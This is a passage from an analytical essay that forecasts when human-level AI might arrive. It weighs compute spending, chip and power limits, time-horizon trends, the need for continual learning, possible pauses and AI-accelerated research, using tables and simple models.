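Patel argued in June 2025 that training compute could not keep growing more than fourfold a year beyond 2030, because of limits on chips, power and the share of the economy that training would take. Progress would then have to come mostly from better methods, where the easy gains would also run out, so the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI would fall sharply. He concluded that forecasters can reasonably disagree about the median, but that the most likely year should fall around the end of this decade. If human-level AI had not arrived by then, he thought the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

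*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, presents a milder version. It places the turning point between 2028 and 2032 and expects progress to slow gradually. The chance of human-level AI arriving in the middle years depends heavily on whether progress slows gradually or collapses.

### How soon the money runs out

Much of the recent growth in compute came from buying more chips. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and a site in Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 in 2026, each about eight times as fast. The roughly nineteenfold increase in the number of chips accounts for more than half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

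80,000 Hours puts the cost of GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million and the growth in spending on such runs at 2.5-fold a year. The world produces roughly $110 trillion a year, and 1% of that is $1.1 trillion, or 27,500 times the cost of GPT-4's run. The number of years T until a single run costs that much is

T = log(27,500) / log(2.5) ≈ 11.

A projection starting from 2022 has one training run costing 1% of world output in 2033. But cost will constrain companies sooner, because they have to pay for whole clusters and most of their compute goes to experiments and serving customers. A training run that costs $6 billion in 2028 would need a cluster worth about $60 billion.

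Total compute budgets are larger still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the yearly growth rates for both companies.

| What the sum covers | Starting amount | Yearly growth | Reaches 1% of world output |
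|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $40 million in 2022 | 2.5-fold | 2033 |
| The cluster for the largest run | $60 billion in 2028 | 2.5-fold | 2031 |
| All of OpenAI's compute | $50 billion in 2026 | 3-fold | 2029 |
| All of Anthropic's compute | $40 billion a year in late 2026 | 4-fold | 2029 |

The whole industry's capital spending was approaching 1% of world output in 2026. On these trends, Anthropic and OpenAI would each spend that much in 2029.

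Whether anyone will pay for more compute depends on AI companies' revenue. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and took in only $4.5 billion. By the end of July 2026, its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion, well above its compute bill. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

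Money has become less of a constraint since Aschenbrenner and Patel wrote, but this can't last unless AI changes the economy. If revenue kept growing threefold a year, You and Bye calculate, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. They aren't predicting that this will happen. Either growth slows within that time or AI takes over a large part of the world's work, and 80,000 Hours thinks that systems earning even a tenth of world output would probably be close to human level. This supports an early peak in the forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about how long the wait would be if revenue growth stalled.

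### Chips, power and building time

The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's AI compute grew about threefold. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the total. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry's. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

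New computing capacity is already growing more slowly than it did just after ChatGPT's release. According to Epoch AI, it grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown. The latest figures include the third quarter of 2026, when Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power as in the second quarter.

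Factories set a harder limit. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the leading AI chips, and AI already takes about half of its most advanced capacity. If that share doubles, further growth will have to wait for new factories. These need advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. 80,000 Hours says that even at full capacity, ASML might support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total compute will grow by about 50% a year instead of threefold. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, growth would then be about 60% slower. Under the even spread over compute requirements, growth has to slow by more than two-thirds before the early years become more likely than the middle ones, so this limit alone is not quite enough to make them so.

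A 2024 estimate suggests that chip supply won't stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected enough chips by 2030 for a run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If the largest run now uses 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and that figure grows 3.6-fold a year, it will reach about 4 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2030. That is less than half the central estimate, but it would pass the bottom of the range in 2029.

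Training compute has also grown because runs last longer, and that source of growth will run out first. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, because much better chips and methods would be available by the end. Developers should reach that length around 2027. Unless they add more chips to compensate, training compute will then grow 2.6-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

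Memory matters too, especially for running models. Epoch AI found that hardware's capacity to run AI agents, accounting for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Forecasts based on FLOP may therefore understate how much AI companies can run, even if they describe training well.

At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would need 40% or more. RAND's estimate for 2028 is about twice as high. 80,000 Hours thinks expansion on this scale is possible but slow, because it requires many new power plants. Price is less of an obstacle, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI and companies could afford two or three times the current price.

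Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies will have to wait longer for each larger expansion of compute. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they commit to a much larger one, so compute grows more slowly when each round takes longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but the accumulated delays pushed the projected date to 2035.

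That slowdown isn't visible yet, since OpenAI's spending on compute is roughly tripling each year. Builders can also beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI says the slowdown could be half as large as estimated. Even the full slowdown would only delay a trillion-dollar cluster from the end of the "very soon" period to the first few years of the "in between" period.

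### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay abilities. They measured ability by time horizon, and their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better methods, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

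If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, both rates can be constant only if F is a power law, which makes growth in time horizons proportional to growth in compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, time horizons take twice as long to double.

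Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in method. The power law held fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening at the high end. The researchers inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores and did not consider the evidence decisive.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress needed comes after growth has slowed. In a version where compute spending flattens, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

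A seven-year delay moves probability into the middle years. If human-level AI would otherwise have arrived in 2030, it would arrive in 2037 instead. A delay of at least seventeen years would be needed to push it into the late years.

In the model, compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI researchers speed up progress without more hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as an input, halving compute growth slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could have a much larger effect, so the forecast holds only until AI starts to speed up its own development substantially.

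Newer measurements have also weakened the seven-year figure. Time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. By September 2026, the best models could do tasks of about three hours at 80% reliability. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take another 5.8 doublings, or less than two years at the new pace and almost three and a half at the old one. If the new pace holds, AI will reach that length in 2028, before compute growth has slowed much, and most of the delay disappears. The slowdown could still delay anything that takes many more doublings, as human-level AI might.

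### Whether better methods can keep up the pace

Algorithmic progress could sustain growth in effective compute after spending levels off. Most estimates put it at about threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold, but their 95% interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold. They start from the growth in time horizons, work out how much effective compute it required, and subtract the growth in training compute. In logarithmic rates,

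growth in A = (growth in Y) / 0.454 − growth in C,

where 0.454 is the percentage increase in horizon from 1% more effective compute. With a seven-month doubling time and training compute growing fourfold a year, this gives 3.4-fold. With a four-month doubling time, it gives 24-fold.

Developers probably found a very effective new use for compute, rather than making their methods 24 times as efficient every year. They now use it for reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning took a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and more than half by late 2026. The compute spent on it could therefore grow much faster than the total for a while, but it no longer can. Aschenbrenner's list of one-time gains should include this one, although he could not have known about it when he wrote. 80,000 Hours is more hopeful,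 concluding from the same history that researchers find a new source of progress every year or two as the old one fades.

Finding new methods takes people as well as chips. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 by March 2025. Two more tenfold increases would give it 300,000 around 2033, far more people than can now do such research. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then.

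Researchers disagree about how much the supply of compute limits discovery. Ege Erdil, in Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives a lot of weight to the need for experimental compute and real-world data, and expects current trends to slow by default. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the compute constraint and finds a good chance that it would not stop AI from speeding up its own software research. If Erdil is right, progress in methods will slow along with compute, but if Forethought is right, it might speed up just as hardware slows.

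80,000 Hours estimates that if compute growth slowed, two years of progress would take three to five years. If growth of the research workforce also slowed dramatically, the same progress would take five to seven years, which is 60% to 71% slower. Progress would have to slow by two-thirds for human-level AI to be more likely in the early years than in the middle ones, so even this pessimistic case does not clearly make the middle years less likely.

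### A sharp fall compared with a gradual one

The next table shows how much the shape of the slowdown matters. Each row uses the earlier even spread over twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. In every row, growth starts at one order of magnitude (tenfold) a year and eventually settles at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

| How growth slows | Early years | Middle years | Late years |
|---|---|---|---|
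| Drops at once at the start of 2031 | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Drops at once at the start of 2034 | 42% | 38% | 20% |
| Shrinks by 15% a year from 2029 | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| Shrinks by 10% a year from 2029 | 37% | 44% | 19% |

The first and third rows give the early years the same probability, but only the first gives the middle years a clearly low one. With a sudden drop, the chance per calendar year falls from 8.3% in 2030 to 1.7% in 2031. With the 15% decline, it is still 4.4% in 2032 and doesn't fall to 1.7% until 2038. With the 10% decline, the middle years are the most likely of the three periods. None of the four forecasts has a second peak.

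A gradual decline seems more likely, because the limits don't all take effect at once. Longer training runs stop helping around 2027, the leading companies run out of room to increase their share of compute a few years later, and the supply of chips and power tightens over roughly the same period. High prices would also draw investment into whatever was scarcest. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years. The AI Futures Project also projects a gradual slowing, according to 80,000 Hours.

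Compute growth could still slow sharply if investors lose confidence. Suppose AI becomes excellent at coding and mathematics but stays poor at long, badly defined projects. Once it had automated the tasks it could do, revenue would stop growing, cheaper rival models would cut into profits, and investors might withdraw within a year or two. This is the most plausible route to the sharp slowdown that Patel describes, and it depends on AI's abilities at least as much as on any physical limit.

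80,000 Hours gives very rough odds of 40% for transformative AI in the next few years, 30% for a medium scenario ending before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If the medium scenario covers 2030 to 2035, its probability averages 5% a year, which is lower than in the fast scenario but far from negligible.

### Slowing down on purpose

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI development, which 80,000 Hours counts among the main reasons human-level AI might arrive later. AI companies paused some training in 2026 over safety concerns, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace that would gain "an extra year or two".

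The pauses delayed new models only briefly. Epoch AI had tested new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models by the time it published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on 17 November. Anthropic's spending and Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter also show no sign of a break in the hardware supply.

If all the leading developers stopped for 2027 and 2028, and this delayed the sudden drop in the table's first row by two years, the share for the early years would fall from 35% to 25%. The share for the middle years would rise from 25% to 32%, and the share for the late years from 40% to 43%.

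A pause that began later could produce two distinct peaks in the chance of human-level AI arriving in a given year. If developers worked at full speed until 2029 and then stopped for two years, that chance would fall almost to zero during the pause and rise again afterwards. But the second peak would come in the early 2030s, and an agreement to pause would have to last more than fifteen years to move it past 2046. The agreement would also have to limit data centre construction, because otherwise developers would resume with many more chips and could quickly make up the lost time.

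A war over Taiwan would destroy that advantage along with most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%. 80,000 Hours thinks developers would keep working for a while with their existing chips, and that new factories in the United States could restore supply within a couple of years. Such a war would also delay human-level AI by years, and any second peak would probably fall in the 2030s.

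## Whether present methods are enough or a new idea is needed

More compute brings human-level AI closer only if present methods can turn it into the abilities that AI still lacks. Developers now train a large language model to predict text and then refine it with reinforcement learning. If scaling up and refining this process is enough, human-level AI will probably arrive early. If it isn't, human-level AI will require a new idea, and nobody can predict when that will come. A forecaster who can't tell which is true has to combine both scenarios in one forecast.

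### Working out the two-branch forecast

Suppose she gives each scenario 50%. If present methods are enough, her dates follow a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If they aren't, the curve is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 10 years. A bell curve's height at its centre is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so the first scenario contributes 0.5 × 0.4 / 1.5, or 13% per year, to the probability density in 2030. The second adds less than 1%, for a total of 14%. The density then falls to 1.3% in 2035 and 2036 and rises to 2% in 2045.

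If she replaces the second curve with a constant 3% chance each year, the density keeps falling after 2030 and the second peak disappears. The table shows two more variations. Its last three columns leave out the small probability that the bell curves assign to years before 2027.

| If present methods are enough | If AI needs a new idea | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | Early years | Middle years | Late years |
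|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2030 (± 1.5 years) | Around 2045 (± 10) | 14% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| Around 2030 (± 1.5 years) | 3% chance every year | 15% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| Around 2030 (± 1.5 years) | Around 2055 (± 10) | 13% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 42% | 17% | 40% |
| Around 2033 (± 4 years) | Around 2045 (± 10) | 4% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 19% | 58% | 23% |

The first forecast has two peaks, but the second peak falls in the middle years, so those years are more likely than the late years. The second forecast has only one peak, yet the middle years are its least likely period. Only the third forecast, in which the new idea probably takes until the 2050s, has two peaks and also has the middle years as its least likely period.

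A forecaster who predicts a second peak needs a positive reason to think the idea can't come soon. In the first row, if a new idea is needed and hasn't yet come, its yearly chance of arriving rises from about 2% in 2032 to 8% in 2045. The forecaster must believe that something will make success four times as likely in 2045 as in 2032, and not knowing when the idea will come is no reason to believe that.

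In the last row, present methods are enough but take longer. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cites Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. If compute for reinforcement learning grew 3.6-fold a year, the increase would take eleven years. Other improvements could shorten the wait. But if present methods succeed only in the 2030s, the two peaks merge and the middle years become the most likely period.

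### What present systems may lack

Patel thinks AI models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. He spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce his podcast, and found models mediocre at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. A human editor notices small mistakes, learns what the audience likes and improves over months. A model may pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after one mistake and handing the next student written instructions.

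In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

His December essay also points out that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. But a company that expected models to learn on the job in three years might still buy the environments, because the skills would earn money in the meantime.

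Patel has a better argument about jobs. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains many such small tasks. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task.

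In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models, which get their power from imitating human text, are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never scale to superintelligence. He cites the human cortex as evidence that a better kind exists. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough to fit in the genome, that let people invent farming and computers, though evolution had prepared them for neither. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language also created one. He doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same.

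In a discussion of his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes allows that someone might build a program that keeps retraining a language model on its own experience. If that worked, the learning would come from the added program rather than from imitation. So the missing idea could be an addition to present systems, and an addition would probably take less time to find than a replacement.

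More generally, Tsvi questions why AI's success at more and more tasks should lead people to expect that it will soon succeed at truly novel ones. Evolution found the ideas behind human intelligence through a vast search, and he thinks researchers have found few of them. Abram replies that AI companies have already changed their methods twice when the old ones reached a limit. A model trained only to predict human text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. In 2022, developers began training models on people's judgements of their answers, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In 2024, they added problems whose answers a computer can check without human judgement.

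Abram also thinks developers can reduce how much data models need. In a competition called the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models on about as much language as a person learns from, and some performed as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These models are far less capable than the best current ones, but the result weakens the claim that the method requires thousands of lifetimes of text.

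People inside AI companies disagree about how hard continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it might be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that it was a serious obstacle. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) still described how to make models learn continually as the next question for the field.

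One partial substitute is to let a model keep notes and read them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* forecasts that this will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using long records. Some models still treat an irrelevant note as important because it appears at the start of their instructions. Patel has also seen a coding assistant undo an improvement because its summary of earlier work left out why he had made it. Better notes would fix some of these failures, but it's hard to write down everything an experienced editor knows.

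### What the results of 2026 show

Scores on some of the hardest tests rose quickly in 2026. In his debate with Tsvi, Abram mentioned ARC-AGI's visual puzzles as something people did better than language models. The ARC Prize Foundation released a new version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, and people can solve all of its environments. The best AI score that month was 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's model scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

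The same model scored 99.9% with a second setup, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model as it works. This suggests that better record-keeping can make up for some of what a model fails to learn, at least within a single test. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could improve over six months in a job.

Scores in mathematics rose as well. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% by September 2026. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between those dates. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), many with proofs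 that a computer can check. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast, called it likely that models would beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but expressed doubt that letting models reason for much longer would solve mathematics as a whole. These results don't settle whether it would.

These results are hard to explain if models can only repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because reinforcement learning is most effective where a computer can check the answer. An editor or a manager often learns whether a decision was right only weeks later, if at all.

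Time horizons cover a wider range of work, but still mostly tasks with a clear measure of success. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 had seemed plausible if progress was very fast. Models fell well short, and the essay calls human-level AI before 2029 substantially less likely than it had seemed. But in March 2026 METR, a group that measures time horizons, tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, because the test has too few tasks that long.

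80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how opinion swung towards later dates for AGI in the second half of 2025 and back again in early 2026, while AI improved steadily. Forecasts should shift much less than opinion did in response to a few months of disappointing or surprising results.

The length of task an AI can complete, called its horizon, also depends on how strictly the result is checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates horizons of up to several years for easily checked software tasks, if the AI's budget equals what a human would cost. At 90% reliability, the horizon is much shorter. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog described a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. One model's horizon fell from about 50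 minutes to 8 when maintainers judged the work.

That is a sixfold reduction, or between two and three doublings. If strict checking always cut horizons by the same factor, models would catch up in less than a year at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. The reduction would matter much more if it grew with task length. Patel's argument implies that it should, because a person has more time to learn on a long job.

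Byrnes has adjusted his view a little. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* in early 2026, he told the podcaster Liron that he no longer predicts a "plateau", because language models can keep improving in some ways while staying weak in others. He admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can do. He still thinks they struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data, and always will. The revised claim is harder to refute with any single benchmark, since someone can always say afterwards that the training data contained something similar.

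Patel thought revenue reflected the gap between AI's impressive test results and its useful work. He expected AI companies to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, without having automated all knowledge work. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to an estimate by You and Bye. AI's usefulness is therefore growing faster than critics of the benchmarks might have guessed, although this revenue is still a small fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year.

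### How long a new idea would take

Most well-known sceptics expect a new idea within a couple of decades. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and might take much longer. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who is sceptical of the present design, as expecting human-level AI in about a decade. Patel thought in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years after companies released a first version. Byrnes guessed "probably 5 to 25 years" in mid-2025, and stressed that nobody knows.

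All four expectations fall mainly in the middle years. If every year in Byrnes's range were equally likely, about three-quarters of the probability would fall between 2032 and 2046. So someone who trusts these sceptics has little reason to switch from an early forecast to a late one.

Scott Alexander gets a similar result without judging any particular technology. On Astral Codex Ten, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last advance of a certain size came t years ago, the chance of waiting more than another s years for the next one is

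t / (t + s).

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance that large is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. He thinks the real waits should be shorter because many more researchers now work on AI.

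A new idea might not produce human-level AI at once. Both waits in the table start in 2027. The table compares immediate success with a five-year delay, about the time from the transformer to ChatGPT.

| Size of the missing idea | Delay after the idea | Early years | Middle years | Late years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (9 years) | None | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Transformer (9 years) | 5 years | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
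| Deep learning (16 years) | None | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Deep learning (16 years) | 5 years | 0% | 48% | 52% |

Alexander expects a shorter delay, since developers spent most of those five years scaling up and have already done that. Byrnes expects the new method to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence within two years, and thinks a single gaming processor might be enough to train it. A commenter replied that a weak version would come first, probably on far larger computers, and that developers could combine it with language models. The main ideas behind language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers needed years to get good results from them. A delay of a few years therefore seems more likely than none, which makes human-level AI less likely in the early years and more likely in the middle ones.

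The obvious objection is that breakthroughs are hard to predict. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* notes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. People have also been predicting for half a century that fusion power is twenty years away. MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, concludes that nobody can rule out either success next year or a long search. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works there, guesses that zero to two more innovations as important as the transformer would be enough.

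This objection applies equally to predictions that the idea won't come in the 2030s. If nobody can date a breakthrough, a forecaster has no grounds for thinking it less likely in a given year of the 2030s than in one of the 2050s. MIRI itself would be surprised if superintelligence took more than twenty years.

A collapse in funding could be the missing reason. AI research went through such a "winter" in the late 1980s and 1990s. Suppose AI needs a new idea, and the yearly chance of success is 3% until 2031, when investors leave and the chance drops to 1%. If funding returned in 2045 and raised the chance to 4%, the density would jump from 0.8% in 2044 to 3% in 2045. But the collapse would have to last more than a decade, and MIRI thinks the present field, with tens of thousands of people looking for better methods, is very different from the field in the 1980s.

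### Signs that separate a fast path from a slow one

In early 2025, Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a fast and a slow scenario and listed signs that would distinguish them. He was forecasting AI that could cheaply replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI gets better at well-defined problems with clear answers, but agents, which pursue a goal on their own over a long period, keep disappointing people well past 2030. In the fast scenario, agents become widely useful in 2026. Even in that scenario, he found it hard to imagine AI reaching his threshold before the end of 2028.

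He expected that, on a fast path, many of his indicators would show major progress in 2025 and almost all of them would in 2026. Several now match that path. Models score very high on hard mathematics, spending on data centres has kept multiplying, and software developers now give agents work that takes people hours. Liron, who has programmed since childhood, told Byrnes that he hardly looks at his own code any more.

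Others are less clear. Newman wanted a larger model to bring a broad advance, preferably before the end of 2025, but Redwood Research judged that progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He also wanted adoption to spread beyond enthusiasts. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

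Newman thought the fast path would need at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, and suspected that continual learning would have to be among them. The pace of breakthroughs is the indicator most relevant to whether present methods are enough, and it has fallen short of the fast path. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries, written in 2026, ends in 2024. Either present methods need fewer new ideas than Newman supposed, or they have improved quickly at tasks that don't need the missing idea.

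Patel proposes two tests of the disputed ability. One is whether an AI can do a small business's taxes despite missing receipts and slow replies. The other is whether an AI video editor can understand his audience after six months as well as a human would. These tests would do more to show whether present methods are enough than further results in software and mathematics, which won't settle the question. If a model passed the second test without a new kind of method, most of the case for human-level AI coming much later would disappear.

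Byrnes expects to find out soon whether language models are enough. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, the forecasters in the first two rows of the earlier table would be about 95% sure that it needs a new idea. The first forecaster's median estimate for its arrival would then be about 2046, because she expects the search for that idea to get easier, and the second's would be about 2053.

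## Whether AI-assisted research makes the middle years less likely

AI now does part of the research that improves AI. If it speeds up that research before compute growth slows, human-level AI could arrive years sooner than it would at today's pace. If the speed-up comes after that, researchers will have to finish the work while compute grows slowly.

Suppose that at the start of 2027, human-level AI is fifteen years of work away at today's pace, and that the pace falls to a third in 2032 because compute growth slows. Without a speed-up from AI, developers do five years' worth of the work by the end of 2031 and need thirty more years for the rest, so human-level AI arrives in 2061. If AI can instead take over the research once developers have done a third of the work, and then finishes the rest almost at once, human-level AI arrives at the end of 2031. A forecaster who can't tell which of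 these will happen would expect human-level AI in either the early years or the late years, but not in the middle years.

### When the speed-up has to begin

The gap closes if AI could also take over somewhat later.

| Share of the work done when AI takes over | Human-level AI arrives |
|---|---|
| One-fifth | End of 2029 |
| One-third | End of 2031 |
| Half | Mid-2039 |
| Two-thirds | End of 2046 |
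| AI never takes over | End of 2061 |

A forecaster who thinks every takeover point is equally likely gives each of the three periods a one-third probability. Her annual probability drops from 6.7% to 2.2% in 2032 and stays there until 2061, so her forecast has no second peak.

AI will probably speed up research by degrees. A simple model, which leaves out the compute slowdown, has the pace double whenever developers finish half of the remaining work. If N years of work remain at today's pace, the first half takes N/2 years. The next quarter of the work takes N/8 years because the pace has doubled, and the next eighth takes N/32. The total is

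N/2 + N/8 + N/32 + … = 2N/3.

Work that would take fifteen years at today's pace takes ten, even though the pace eventually rises without limit. If an unlimited speed-up began half-way through the work, the total would still be 7.5 years, because developers would do the first half at today's pace.

In the doubling model, only cases in which human-level AI would otherwise have arrived by mid-2034 move into the early years. Cases in which it would have arrived between 2047 and 2056 move into the middle years, so the middle years gain more cases than they lose. The next table assumes that the remaining work is equally likely to take any length of time up to fifty years at today's pace.

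| Pace of research | Early years | Middle years | Late years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace throughout | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Doubles whenever half the remaining work is done | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Five times today's pace from 2029 onwards | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Five times today's pace from 2032 onwards | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Five times today's pace in 2029–2031, then a third of today's | 34% | 10% | 56% |

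The middle years become the least likely period only if research speeds up before 2032 and then slows sharply. In the last row, the pace falls fifteenfold at the start of 2032. Slower compute growth alone would not easily explain that drop, since the AI systems that made research five times faster in 2031 would still exist.

### How much of the research AI already does

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, and it means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work but was not fully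 autonomous in any area.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Companies have no standard way to make such measurements. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself warned about using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The index also measures AI's part in the work, not how much faster the work goes.

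Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast. The whole job then goes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast, a relationship known as Amdahl's law. If the 26% took no time at all, research would go about 1.35 times as fast as if people did everything. A fivefold speed-up requires AI to do at least 80% of the work, even if it does that part instantly. Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's staff now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

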